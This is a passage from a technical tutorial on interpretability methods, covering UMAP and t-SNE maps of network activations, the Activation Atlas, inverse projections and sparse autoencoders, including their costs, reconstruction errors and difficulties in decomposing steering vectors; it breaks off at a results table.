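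### Axes, sizes and gaps

In both methods, the loss depends on the map only through the distances between its points. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map leaves the loss unchanged, so "left" and "up" have no meaning. Even with the orientation fixed, a step to the right can correspond to quite different changes in the activations in different parts of the map. In a PCA plot, each axis corresponds to the same direction in activation space everywhere.

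The sizes of groups and the gaps between them can also mislead, and this can be proved for UMAP. If two groups of activations are far enough apart, the k nearest neighbours of every activation lie in its own group. Multiplying all distances within one group by 10, and moving the groups further apart if needed to keep the same neighbours, makes ρ_i and σ_i in that group ten times larger. Neighbours at distances 10, 20 and 30 then get weights of 1, 0.62 and 0.38, just as neighbours at 1, 2 and 3 did. The weights v_ij are therefore unchanged, and the loss depends on the activations only through these weights. The same maps are optimal for both datasets, even though one group is now ten times as wide and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

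Nearly the same argument applies to t-SNE, because its σ_i also adapts to the local scale, except that distant pairs keep a tiny weight instead of none. In both methods, a group's area on the map depends largely on how many points it contains, since repulsion spreads the points out. The UMAP library has an option called densMAP, off by default, that adds a term to the loss to make local densities on the map correlate with the original ones.

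A map can also show gaps that don't exist in the activations. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, 2,305 activations can all be the same distance apart, but in a plane at most three points can be. A two-dimensional map of those activations therefore has to place some pairs closer together than others.

Suppose we record 10,000 activations from the two-feature layer and add a little noise so that no two are identical. UMAP should draw four clusters: about 8,100 points with neither feature, 900 with only the first, 900 with only the second, and 100 with both. In the layer, the activations for "neither" and "both" are twice as far apart as those for "first only" and "second only" (1.79 compared with 0.89), but nothing in UMAP's loss makes the first gap larger on the map. The map also doesn't show that the activation for "both" is the sum of the activations for "first only" and "second only". Because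 each combination of features gets its own cluster, the first feature appears in two clusters, and ten independent features could produce 1,024 clusters, where ICA would need ten components.

Couplet and colleagues measured how much a good t-SNE map preserves, using gene-expression data from 23,822 mouse brain cells rather than network activations. On average, 41% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were also among its ten nearest on the map, and the rank correlation between original and map distances was 0.51. Even a carefully tuned map can therefore misplace more than half of the closest neighbours.

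### Placing new activations

Standard t-SNE can't place new activations on an existing map, because it adjusts the map positions directly and doesn't learn a function from activations to positions. Scikit-learn's implementation therefore has no separate transform method. Adding an activation requires fitting the map again, and a second fit may look different even on the same data.

UMAP has a transform that adds new activations to an existing map. It finds a new activation's nearest neighbours in the fitted data, starts from a weighted average of their map positions, and then optimises the new position while keeping the old points fixed. UMAP scales the neighbours' weights to a fixed sum however far away they are, so it places even an activation unlike anything in the fitted data near some of the fitted points. Users can set a maximum distance beyond which UMAP ignores neighbours, but by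 default it sets no limit for ordinary distances.

The library also includes a parametric version of UMAP, which trains a neural network to compute map positions with the same loss. The trained network can then place a new activation on the map in one pass.

*Inverse transforms*, a tutorial in UMAP's documentation, describes a function that converts a map position back into an approximate vector in the original space. The function uses the fitted points near that position and can require a lot of computation. In the tutorial's examples with small images of handwritten digits, many positions between two digits give plausible intermediate shapes. Positions in wide gaps give strange shapes, and positions outside the map's outer boundary often return one of the original vectors.

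### The Activation Atlas

The best-known map of a network's activations, from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), does not use an inverse mapping. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1. For a given layer, they kept one activation per photograph, at a random position away from the edges, and used UMAP to lay out the activations on a plane.

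They then divided the plane into a grid. For each cell c, they went back to the activations that had landed in it and averaged those:

v_c = (1/n_c) Σ x_i, summed over the n_c activations in the cell.

The average is a vector in the layer's own space, so the team never had to convert a map position into an activation. UMAP only decides which activations go into the same average. Finally, the team optimised an image for each cell, so that the activation h it produces points in the direction of v_c. The objective was

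(h · v_c)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ · ‖v_c‖)^n,

which is the dot product multiplied by a power of the cosine similarity, so it puts more emphasis on the angle. They also labelled each cell with the class it supported most, using the same gradient estimate that Olah and colleagues had used for their NMF groups.

The atlas of the middle layer mixed4c shows animal heads in one corner, followed by fur, legs and paws on various kinds of ground, then sand and water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. Some paths across the map follow a recognisable change, such as from one person to a crowd. Carter and colleagues point out that they drew these paths on the finished map and don't know what the paths look like in the original space.

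The atlas can also show what an activation contributes to a class. In mixed4d, the cells that support "fireboat" form separate groups for windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly. No single cell at this layer represents a fireboat, which suggests that later layers combine the parts.

Averaging can make an icon ambiguous. Suppose a cell in the two-feature layer contains equal numbers of activations with only the first feature and only the second. Their average is (0.8, 0.4), an activation that never occurs but is exactly half of (1.6, 0.8), the activation when both features are present. Changing the length of v_c only multiplies the objective above by a constant, so the best image is the same in both cases. An icon that combines two things could therefore mean that they occur together or that the cell mixes activations in which they occur separately.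 A researcher has to look at the individual activations in the cell to find out which.

Rare activations disappear in a similar way. If one in a hundred activations in a cell represents something unusual, it contributes 1% of the average. Carter and colleagues note that a poorly chosen grid size can hide important features, and in some of their interactive views the cells get smaller as the viewer zooms in. They also tried averaging the activations in clusters found by k-means and similar methods, which don't depend on the map. The resulting images seemed less interpretable to them, but they report no formal comparison.

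An atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to make. Its layout is sensitive to UMAP's settings, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers or models. This makes it hard to see what changed between versions of a network by comparing their atlases.

### Can a map position go back into the network?

To ablate or steer a component, a researcher needs to know what to subtract from an activation or add to it. A t-SNE map doesn't provide this, because moving left on the map doesn't correspond to a fixed direction in activation space. t-SNE also has no function g from map positions back to activations, so the researcher can't compute the change g(s′) − g(s) for a move from position s to s′. The map may show an interesting group, but the researcher can't test it by moving a point.

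One response is to learn an inverse. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network called NNInv to predict the original vector from its position on a map. This works with any mapping method, including t-SNE, and can return a vector for every position, including those with no data point.

However, these vectors cover very little of the original space. In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea tested six inverse methods, all the ones they knew of. They estimated the data's local dimension by applying PCA to each point's 120 nearest neighbours and counting the components that carried at least 1% of the variance. They then mapped the data, applied the inverse and measured the dimension again. The table shows results for three of the methods on artificial clusters, sensor readings of human activities and images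 of handwritten digits.

| Data | Original | UMAP with NNInv | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in 30 dimensions | 29.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Activity sensors | 24.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 20.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Two other methods reproduce every recorded point exactly, but their output elsewhere is also essentially two-dimensional. The sixth method's output had more dimensions, but the digits it reconstructed were little more than noise.

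None of these datasets contains network activations, but the result should carry over. Suppose g is a smooth function from the plane to a layer with 2,304 dimensions. From any point on the map, small steps can change the output of g along at most two directions, so editing by difference with g would leave the other 2,302 dimensions unchanged there. The edit is possible, which weakens the claim that a map position can never be fed back into the network. But the two directions vary across the map and depend on the particular map and inverse, so they don't identify anything that the network uses.

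*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. One network compresses the information that the map loses into 16 extra numbers, and another rebuilds the vector from these numbers and the map position. The paper demonstrates this on the internal vectors of StyleGAN2, an image generator. A user picks a frowning dog and a smiling one on the map, then moves a slider until the first dog smiles. This intervenes on the network's internal vectors, but the slider changes the 16 extra numbers while the map position stays fixed, so the edit uses the information that the map had discarded.

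A different approach is to explain the forward mapping exactly. Arcadia Science's *From black box to glass box* (2025) uses parametric UMAP with a ReLU network that has no constant terms. For such a network, the map position of an input x is

y = J(x) · x,

where J(x) is the 2 × d matrix of derivatives at x. The product splits into one contribution per input coordinate, and the contributions add up exactly to the position. The Arcadia team applied this to gene-expression data, where it measures how much each gene contributes to a cell's position. On a map of activations, it could do the same for neurons.

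Researchers can also use J(x) to choose an intervention. The smallest change to x that moves its position by Δy is Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Δy, if the change is small enough for J to stay constant. Unlike a t-SNE position, this gives a researcher a specific vector to add to an activation. But infinitely many other changes would move the point by the same amount, because J ignores d − 2 dimensions, and the network under study may respond strongly to those dimensions. The attributions are exact for the network that computes the map, which is a different network from the one that produced the activations.

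This exactness also makes an activation's position on the map depend on its length, because without constant terms, doubling an activation doubles its map coordinates. Couplet and colleagues made t-SNE more interpretable in another way, by building each point's projection from three shared matrices. Their map preserved only 16% of the ten nearest neighbours, down from 41%, although the correlation between distances rose to 0.62.

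### Attention and MLP outputs in language models

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a 2026 ICLR blog post, compared PCA and UMAP on activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B processing text from old books. (The post names GPT-2 Large but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2 model.) In the middle layers, attention and MLP outputs occupied separate regions. The team believed nobody had documented this before.

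For UMAP, they measured distance by the angle between activations because they hypothesized that features correspond to directions. Fitting the map to all 5.8 million LLaMA activations was impractical, so they fitted it to a random 100,000 and used the transform to place a different 500,000. Because UMAP is partly random, they repeated the procedure several times, and the separation appeared every time.

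PCA showed the separation too, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of UMAP. But the team averaged the activations over 64 texts before plotting the principal components. This reduces independent variation between texts to an eighth, so two overlapping groups can look cleanly separated. The UMAP plots avoid this problem because they used individual activations. Different weight matrices produce the two kinds of output, which makes the separation less surprising. It also doesn't show that the two kinds have different functions.

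In some runs, a few LLaMA activations landed so far away that all the others were squeezed into a small part of the map. The team traced some of these outliers to the source text. One came from the full stop after a recipe's title. Another 137 came from a different text, nearly all from vertical bars, probably in a table. The full stop and the bars nearly overlapped on the map, but the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only 0.08, compared with about 0.9 among the bars. The fixed sum of the neighbours' weights in UMAP's transform may explain the overlap, because even an activation unlike all the others must be attached to some neighbours. The researchers spent a day adjusting the settings but could not remove the outliers entirely.

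### Browsing SAE latents

A map can also show components, such as SAE latents, instead of activations. An SAE can have too many latents to read one by one. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a browser for 36,864 latents from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model. For each latent, they collected the 16 contexts that most strongly activated it and had GPT-5 mini describe what the contexts had in common. They then used another model to turn each description into a vector, and a hierarchical version of UMAP to arrange the vectors on several levels of maps.

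In Marcílio-Jr and Eler's browser, a user starts with a map of a few representative latents and opens a region to see the others in it. Opening one representative for punctuation and symbols showed 20 latents, which formed groups for programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators. Marcílio-Jr and Eler argue that flat maps of all latents at once, like the one on Neuronpedia, are too cluttered for this kind of search. They illustrate the browser with examples but don't test whether it helps people find more.

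This map positions latents by their descriptions, so two neighbouring latents have similar descriptions but may point in unrelated directions. An error in a description also becomes an error on the map. The prompt to GPT-5 mini marked the activating tokens with double angle brackets, and several descriptions mention such brackets as if they were part of the text. The group of placeholder markers, which includes empty double angle brackets, may therefore partly reflect the prompt.

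Marcílio-Jr and Eler also use the map to look for rare concepts, taking latents with small regions or isolated positions as candidates. These properties show that a latent's description is unusual, but the latent may still be active often. Counting how often it is active would measure this directly. To find latents with similar directions, a researcher could fit UMAP to the directions instead, or simply list the latents with the highest cosine similarity.

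### From a map to a test

A map is most useful for suggesting groups and contrasts that nobody had thought to look for. If a cluster looks interesting, the next step is to check how many of its activations' nearest neighbours in the full space belong to the same cluster. Distances between clusters should also come from the full space. A linear classifier can then test whether a single direction separates the cluster from the rest on new activations. If it fails, the cluster may still be real, because a curved boundary might separate it, but there is no single direction to steer with. If it succeeds, the difference between the two groups' average activations is a candidate direction to ablate or add.

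Carter and colleagues compared pairs of similar classes by placing activations from left to right according to which class they supported, and using t-SNE to group similar ones vertically. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one icon on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball, and it supported "baseball" more than any other class. The team guessed that the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink gums. To test this, they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

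They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images each, with patches of random noise for comparison. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two out of five images. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised this to about half. Other researchers' computer-optimised patches fool networks much more reliably, but people had predicted the effect of these ten by looking at a map.

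The experiment shows that pasting in a baseball can change InceptionV1's label from "grey whale" to shark, but not that a single shared detector is responsible, since the baseball changes many activations at once. The averages in the atlas would allow a more direct test, because they are vectors in the layer's own space. A researcher could remove the direction of the stitching cell's average from the activations of the altered photograph and see whether the label returns to "grey whale".

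## Autoencoders with a narrow layer and with a sparse one

An autoencoder learns an encoder, which turns an activation into scores, and a decoder, which turns the scores back into an activation. t-SNE does not learn this reverse mapping.

An autoencoder learns nothing useful if it can copy its input, so its design has to prevent copying. A narrow autoencoder has fewer latents than the activation has entries, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how many latents are active at once.

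### The narrow autoencoder

With k latents and activations of d entries, the simplest autoencoder computes

s = σ(W_e x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d s + b_d.

W_e is a k × d matrix, W_d is a d × k matrix, b_e and b_d are constants, and σ is a function applied to each entry. The loss is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over the recorded activations, and gradient descent reduces it.

Without σ, the network is linear, and its reconstruction is W_d W_e x plus a constant. The reconstruction can vary along at most k directions, and the first k principal components give the smallest squared error of any k directions. A fully trained linear autoencoder therefore gives the same reconstructions as PCA with k components.

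The linear autoencoder's latents need not be the principal components, however. For any invertible k × k matrix Q, replacing W_e with Q W_e and W_d with W_d Q⁻¹ leaves the product W_d W_e and the loss unchanged, but makes each score a linear combination of the old ones. Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the random starting values. The autoencoder therefore finds the PCA subspace but loses the order, orthogonality and nesting of the components, and it takes longer to fit than PCA.

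### Non-linear codes have no preferred axes

Adding non-linear layers to the encoder and decoder lets the autoencoder fit curved surfaces, so it may need fewer latents than PCA. In the two-feature layer, where PCA with one component did not distinguish the two features, a non-linear autoencoder with one latent can reconstruct all four activations exactly. The encoder maps them to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the decoder maps these numbers back to the four activations along a bent line.

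The single score is hard to interpret, though. Any four different numbers in any order would work as well, so a higher score need not mean that more of anything is present. More generally, any invertible function h can transform the scores if the decoder first undoes it. In the linear case h had to be a matrix, but now it can distort the space of scores in almost any way.

Requiring independent scores fixed this problem for linear ICA, but not here. Suppose an autoencoder has found two continuous, independent scores. We can stretch each one until its distribution is Gaussian with variance 1. As in linear ICA, two such scores remain independent Gaussians when we rotate them by any angle. If we then reverse the stretching, the new scores are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on both of the originals. A decoder that undoes these steps produces the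 same activations, so we cannot tell which pair is right, however much data we have.

Nonlinear ICA is not identifiable without further assumptions. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for methods that try to give each underlying factor its own latent. Unsupervised training cannot guarantee this separation without assumptions about both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on image data and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

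A narrow non-linear autoencoder can show how few numbers are needed to describe a layer's activations, but its individual latents mean little without further assumptions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions and that only a few of these directions are present at a time.

### Widening the code

An SAE can use the same two equations as the simplest autoencoder, with ReLU as σ. The differences are that k is usually larger than d and that the loss includes a penalty on the scores. In the form that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet, the loss is the average of

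‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ s_j ‖w_j‖,

where w_j is the j-th column of W_d, the direction that latent j writes. The second term is an L1 penalty, which means that it adds up the sizes of the scores. It includes the length of w_j because the network could otherwise make the penalty tiny by shrinking the scores and lengthening the directions.

A wide autoencoder has enough latents to copy every activation exactly. With 2d latents, it could use one for each neuron's positive values and one for its negative values. About half of the latents would then be active on a typical activation. The penalty for this would be large, so training favors directions that describe each activation with a small total score.

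Superposition is the reason for widening the code, since a narrow code would have to drop or blend most of the features. Sparsity makes it possible to recover the scores, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that recovering them exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

An SAE's encoder only approximates the exact solution for the sparse scores. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that the encoder has the form of the first step of a standard iterative algorithm for finding these scores, with learned weights in place of fixed ones. More steps would give more accurate scores but take more compute. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms before choosing the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the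 network itself can't extract with its simple layers.

### Why sparsity picks out a1 and a2

In the two-feature layer, the activation a2 = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. If one latent has a2 as its direction, its score is 1 and the L1 penalty is 1. If the latents are aligned with the neurons instead, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8 and the penalty is 1.4. Averaged over all four activations, the penalty is 0.2 with a1 and a2 as the directions and 0.24 with the neurons.

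No other pair of directions gives a lower L1 penalty. A straight line is the shortest route between two points, so building an activation of length 1 from directions of length 1 always takes scores that add up to at least 1. The total is exactly 1 only if the activation lies along one of the directions. Any pair that reproduces every activation therefore needs scores that total at least 1 for a1 and at least 1 for a2, and only the pair a1 and a2 reaches this minimum. The L1 penalty on scores thus selects this pair, whereas NMF left the choice open.

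The argument depends on having only two latents. A third latent along a1 + a2 would reduce the penalty for the activation with both features from 2 to 1.79, although it represents the co-occurrence of two features rather than a single feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem whether SAEs on language models learn such combinations.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

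The L1 penalty also makes the scores too small. For an activation equal to a2, the SAE minimises (1 − s)² + λs, so the best score is 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Two later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents rather than the size of their scores. TopK keeps the K largest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents, so their number can vary from token to token.

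We can compare ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK on the two-feature layer, using an encoder with the same directions as the decoder. The encoder takes the dot products of the activation with a1 and a2, which are 1 and 0.6 if only the first feature is present. The 0.6 is interference, and ReLU needs a constant of −0.6 to remove it. The JumpReLU threshold in the table is 0.7, and TopK keeps one latent.

| Features present | Dot products | ReLU with constant −0.6 | JumpReLU | TopK |
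|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| first only | 1 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| second only | 0.6 and 1 | 0 and 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| both | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1 and 1 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1.6 for one, 0 for the other |

ReLU identifies the right latents but underestimates the score of a feature that occurs alone. JumpReLU and TopK score single features correctly but make errors in the rarer case where both features occur together. JumpReLU then overestimates both scores, and TopK misses one feature because it keeps only one latent.

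An encoder whose directions differ from the decoder's could use the exact formulas for s1 and s2 here, so most recent SAEs learn the encoder and decoder matrices separately. In a layer with superposition, some interference remains and the threshold still matters.

### Cunningham and colleagues on Pythia

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE latents with the components of older methods. The experiments mainly used the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries. The SAEs used ReLU, an L1 penalty and a single matrix for both encoding and decoding. Training on 5 to 50 million activations took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

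To score thousands of latents without human readers, the team used an automated procedure that researchers at OpenAI had introduced for neurons. It runs as follows:

1. Record the latent's scores on short fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and pick the 20 fragments with the highest scores.
2. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the score at each token, and ask for a description of what activates the latent.
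3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the score at each token of ten other fragments, five high-scoring and five random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

The correlation is the latent's interpretability score. The first five latents of one SAE scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words beginning with it, and GPT-4 described the one that scored −0.11 as "actions performed by a subject or object".

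The main comparison used 150 components per method and an SAE with twice as many latents as the activation has entries. The baselines were PCA, ICA, the raw coordinates of the residual stream and random directions. The latents scored far higher than all of these in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. They scored about the same as ICA in layer 4 and barely higher than the alternatives in the last layer. ICA was the best of the other methods, even though the team fitted it to only about 4 million activations because it converged slowly. Liu and Han's later fits of ICA did much better. The raw coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as we'd expect in a basis that is not privileged.

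Part of this gap could come from how the methods produce scores. A principal component is positive on about half of all activations, while an SAE latent is zero until the activation passes a threshold. A description such as "words beginning with W" can predict many exact zeros but not small fluctuations around zero. To test this, the team kept only the K largest PCA or ICA scores for each activation, where K was the average number of active latents in an SAE trained on the same layer. This removed only a small part of the gap, so the directions themselves must matter.

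Cunningham and colleagues also found that SAEs with fewer latents than activation dimensions had about the same interpretability scores as larger SAEs, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The advantage over PCA therefore doesn't depend on having more components than dimensions, and a high interpretability score is not evidence of superposition.

### Patching a sentence about Alice and Bob

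An interpretability score shows that a latent can be described, but not that it affects the model. To test for an effect, Cunningham and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which Alice and Bob went to a shop and Alice gave a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob" and saved the latents' scores in one layer. They then edited the activations for the original sentence by difference, moving selected scores to their saved values, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the "Vanessa" version.

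In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, reaching a given level of agreement took fewer edits to SAE latents than to principal components, and the SAE edits changed the activations less. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. The information that distinguishes Bob from Vanessa is therefore spread across fewer SAE latents than principal components.

PCA does better when every component is patched, because patching all 1,024 principal components replaces the whole activation and reproduces the "Vanessa" predictions exactly. Patching every SAE latent leaves the original reconstruction error in place, so the predictions still differ somewhat, and the difference was larger for SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The comparison covers only one task, with 50 examples.

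The team examined several latents individually. One in Pythia-70M was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words such as "let's". Other latents responded to apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". These latents can be described and affect the model's output, but the team had searched for them, so they don't show how common such latents are.

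### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

Cunningham and colleagues had trouble with MLP layers, where many latents never became active. Bricken and colleagues succeeded on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons by using 8 billion activations and resetting inactive latents during training. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. They judged that more data made the latents easier to interpret.

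Templeton and colleagues then trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Some latents were related to deception, security flaws in code and other risks. The team cautions that a latent for lying may show only that the model represents the concept of lying.

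The team counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on 10 million tokens. By that measure, 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Some dead latents may respond to things that occur less than once in 10 million tokens, but the team expected better training to reduce their number.

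Since then, several groups have released SAEs for open models, so researchers can use them without training their own. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) added TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with up to 128,000 latents each. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released JumpReLU SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

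McDougall and colleagues tested how well a language model could use a latent's description to tell which texts activate it. The model did slightly better on latents that were active on fewer tokens. The team also added a penalty on frequently active latents, which eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens. The penalty may help with labelling, but a model might represent some properties, such as position in a sentence, on most tokens. The penalty forces the SAE to represent these properties in some other way or leave them out.

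### What fitting and transforming cost

Transforming an activation takes one multiplication by W_e and a threshold. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, an SAE with 16,384 latents takes about 38 million multiply-adds per token, roughly 2% of what the model itself uses. The computation grows with the number of latents, and an encoder with a million latents takes 2.4 billion multiply-adds, about as many as the model. The decoder can take much less computation because it only uses the directions of the active latents.

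Fitting an SAE takes far more computation. Each training step encodes and decodes the activations and computes gradients, which takes about 226 million multiply-adds per activation with 16,384 latents. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this size on 4 billion tokens each. Training one therefore takes about 0.9 quintillion multiply-adds, or 170,000 times as many as computing the covariance matrix for PCA on a million activations. Running the model on those tokens to collect the activations takes even more, about 8 quintillion.

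For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations and reused them. Eight billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes in total. They estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days costs at least ten times less than recomputing them once. Reading them fast enough then became a problem, because training a single SAE without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

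The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different levels of sparsity. The whole project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, mostly because it covered every layer at several widths. One training step for an SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training one on 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

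Researchers must choose the number of latents before training, and changing it requires retraining. In a TopK SAE, they also set the number of active latents in advance, while in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs they control it indirectly through the strength of a penalty. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide a layer into sparse components.

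### How much of the model survives

The decoder only approximately inverts the encoder. In the two-feature layer, the ReLU encoder from the table gives a score of 0.4 when only the first feature is present, and the decoder returns (0.4, 0) instead of (1, 0). If we encode this reconstruction, the first dot product is 0.4, below the 0.6 needed to activate the latent, so the feature disappears.

The share of variance that an SAE explains is the most common measure of such errors, but extreme activations can distort it. In the example from the PCA section, one coordinate with huge values at the first token of each text accounted for 46% of the variance. An SAE that reproduced this coordinate perfectly and explained half of the remaining variance would explain 73% of the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports the unexplained variance of 44 released SAEs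 both in total and for content alone. Published percentages are also hard to compare because the releases prepare their data differently. Gemma Scope leaves out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while Qwen-Scope filters out activations of large norm without specifying the exact threshold.

A more direct test is to replace a layer's activations with the reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text. Cunningham and colleagues did this in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, and perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so it rose from 3.22 to 3.69.

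Researchers often convert such a rise into loss recovered:

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model).

Here L_model is the original loss, L_SAE is the loss with reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss when every activation in the layer is set to zero. If zeroing the layer made the model guess uniformly among 50,000 tokens, L_zero would be 10.82 and the loss recovered would be 94%. This percentage makes the loss of ability look small only because the baseline is a model that barely works.

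The reconstructions look worse when measured by equivalent training compute, which is the compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the one running on reconstructions. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A rise from 3.22 to 3.69 then corresponds to a model trained with about a fifteenth of the compute. The same reconstructions would score 7% on this measure and 94% on the other. The exponent is an assumption, but Gao and colleagues found a similar fraction, about a tenth, in their experiment on GPT-4.

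The damage also depends on where the SAE is placed. In Gemma 2, Lieberum et al. found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing the output of a single attention or MLP layer, although the share of unexplained variance was about the same. All later layers read the residual stream, while one layer's output is only a small part of it. In Qwen3-1.7B, He et al. found a different order, with attention outputs doing worst. Lieberum et al. recorded attention before the attention layer's final matrix and He et al. recorded it after, which may explain some of the disagreement.

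In the same Qwen model, SAEs on the residual stream preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, much less in the next few, and more again in deeper layers. The variance explained was substantial at every layer. Allowing more active latents also improved the model's predictions but hardly changed the variance explained. A researcher who plans to use reconstructions inside a model should therefore measure the model's loss with the reconstructions in place.

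One remedy is to train the SAE on the model's predictions too. McDougall and colleagues briefly retrained some of their SAEs with a loss that also includes the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when reconstructions replace the activations. This favours latents that affect the output over those that only account for variance, but it requires passing gradients through the language model at every training step.

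### Why an SAE misreads steering vectors

Steering vectors are often computed as a difference in means, for example the mean activation on answers that accept correction minus the mean on answers that don't. Passing such a vector through an SAE would be useful if it showed which latents the vector contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE, using a vector for corrigibility (the willingness to be corrected) built from 340 pairs of prompts. The resulting decomposition was misleading for two reasons.

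First, the steering vector was a difference between activations, which is not a typical activation. It was much shorter than the activations the SAE had trained on, so the encoder's constants outweighed it. The two latents that scored highest for the steering vector, at 95.0 and 36.3, also scored highest for a vector of zeros, at 89.1 and 35.9. Most of the steering vector's apparent content therefore came from the encoder's constants.

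Lengthening the vector does not solve this, because it cannot restore the component that is lost when one activation is subtracted from another. Ordinary activations share this component whatever the text, and the encoder's constants compensate for it. For the latent with the highest score, the activations contribute a large negative amount and the constant adds 86.2, so the total is usually near zero.

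The second problem is that SAE scores cannot be negative. Suppose a steering vector in the two-feature layer is a1 − a2 = (0.4, −0.8), which adds the first feature and removes the second. Its true scores are 1 and −1. Even an encoder with the exact formulas outputs 1 and 0, because ReLU replaces the −1 with zero. The decoder then returns the vector (1, 0), which adds the first feature without removing the second.

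In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt were more active on the negative kind. An SAE applied to the steering vector can't represent their decrease, and may wrongly activate other latents instead. For example, one latent was active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Another latent had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the first and was rarely active on either kind of prompt. Because the two directions are nearly opposite, a vector pointing away from the first points roughly towards the second, so the SAE activated the second.

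Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and subtracting their scores. In the example, this gives the correct result, (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). Both inputs are ordinary activations, so the encoder's constants work as intended. However, the result includes the errors of two reconstructions, and they left testing the method to future work.

### Latents with two signs

Zhu and colleagues instead change the SAE to keep the K scores with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. One latent in this SAE, called AbsTopK, was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. A standard SAE would need two latents for this contrast.

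They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four small models and report that AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. They also steered two of the models towards refusing harmful requests. The table shows their results for one layer of each model. HarmBench measures safety and MMLU measures general knowledge, and higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | Gemma 2 2B, MMLU |
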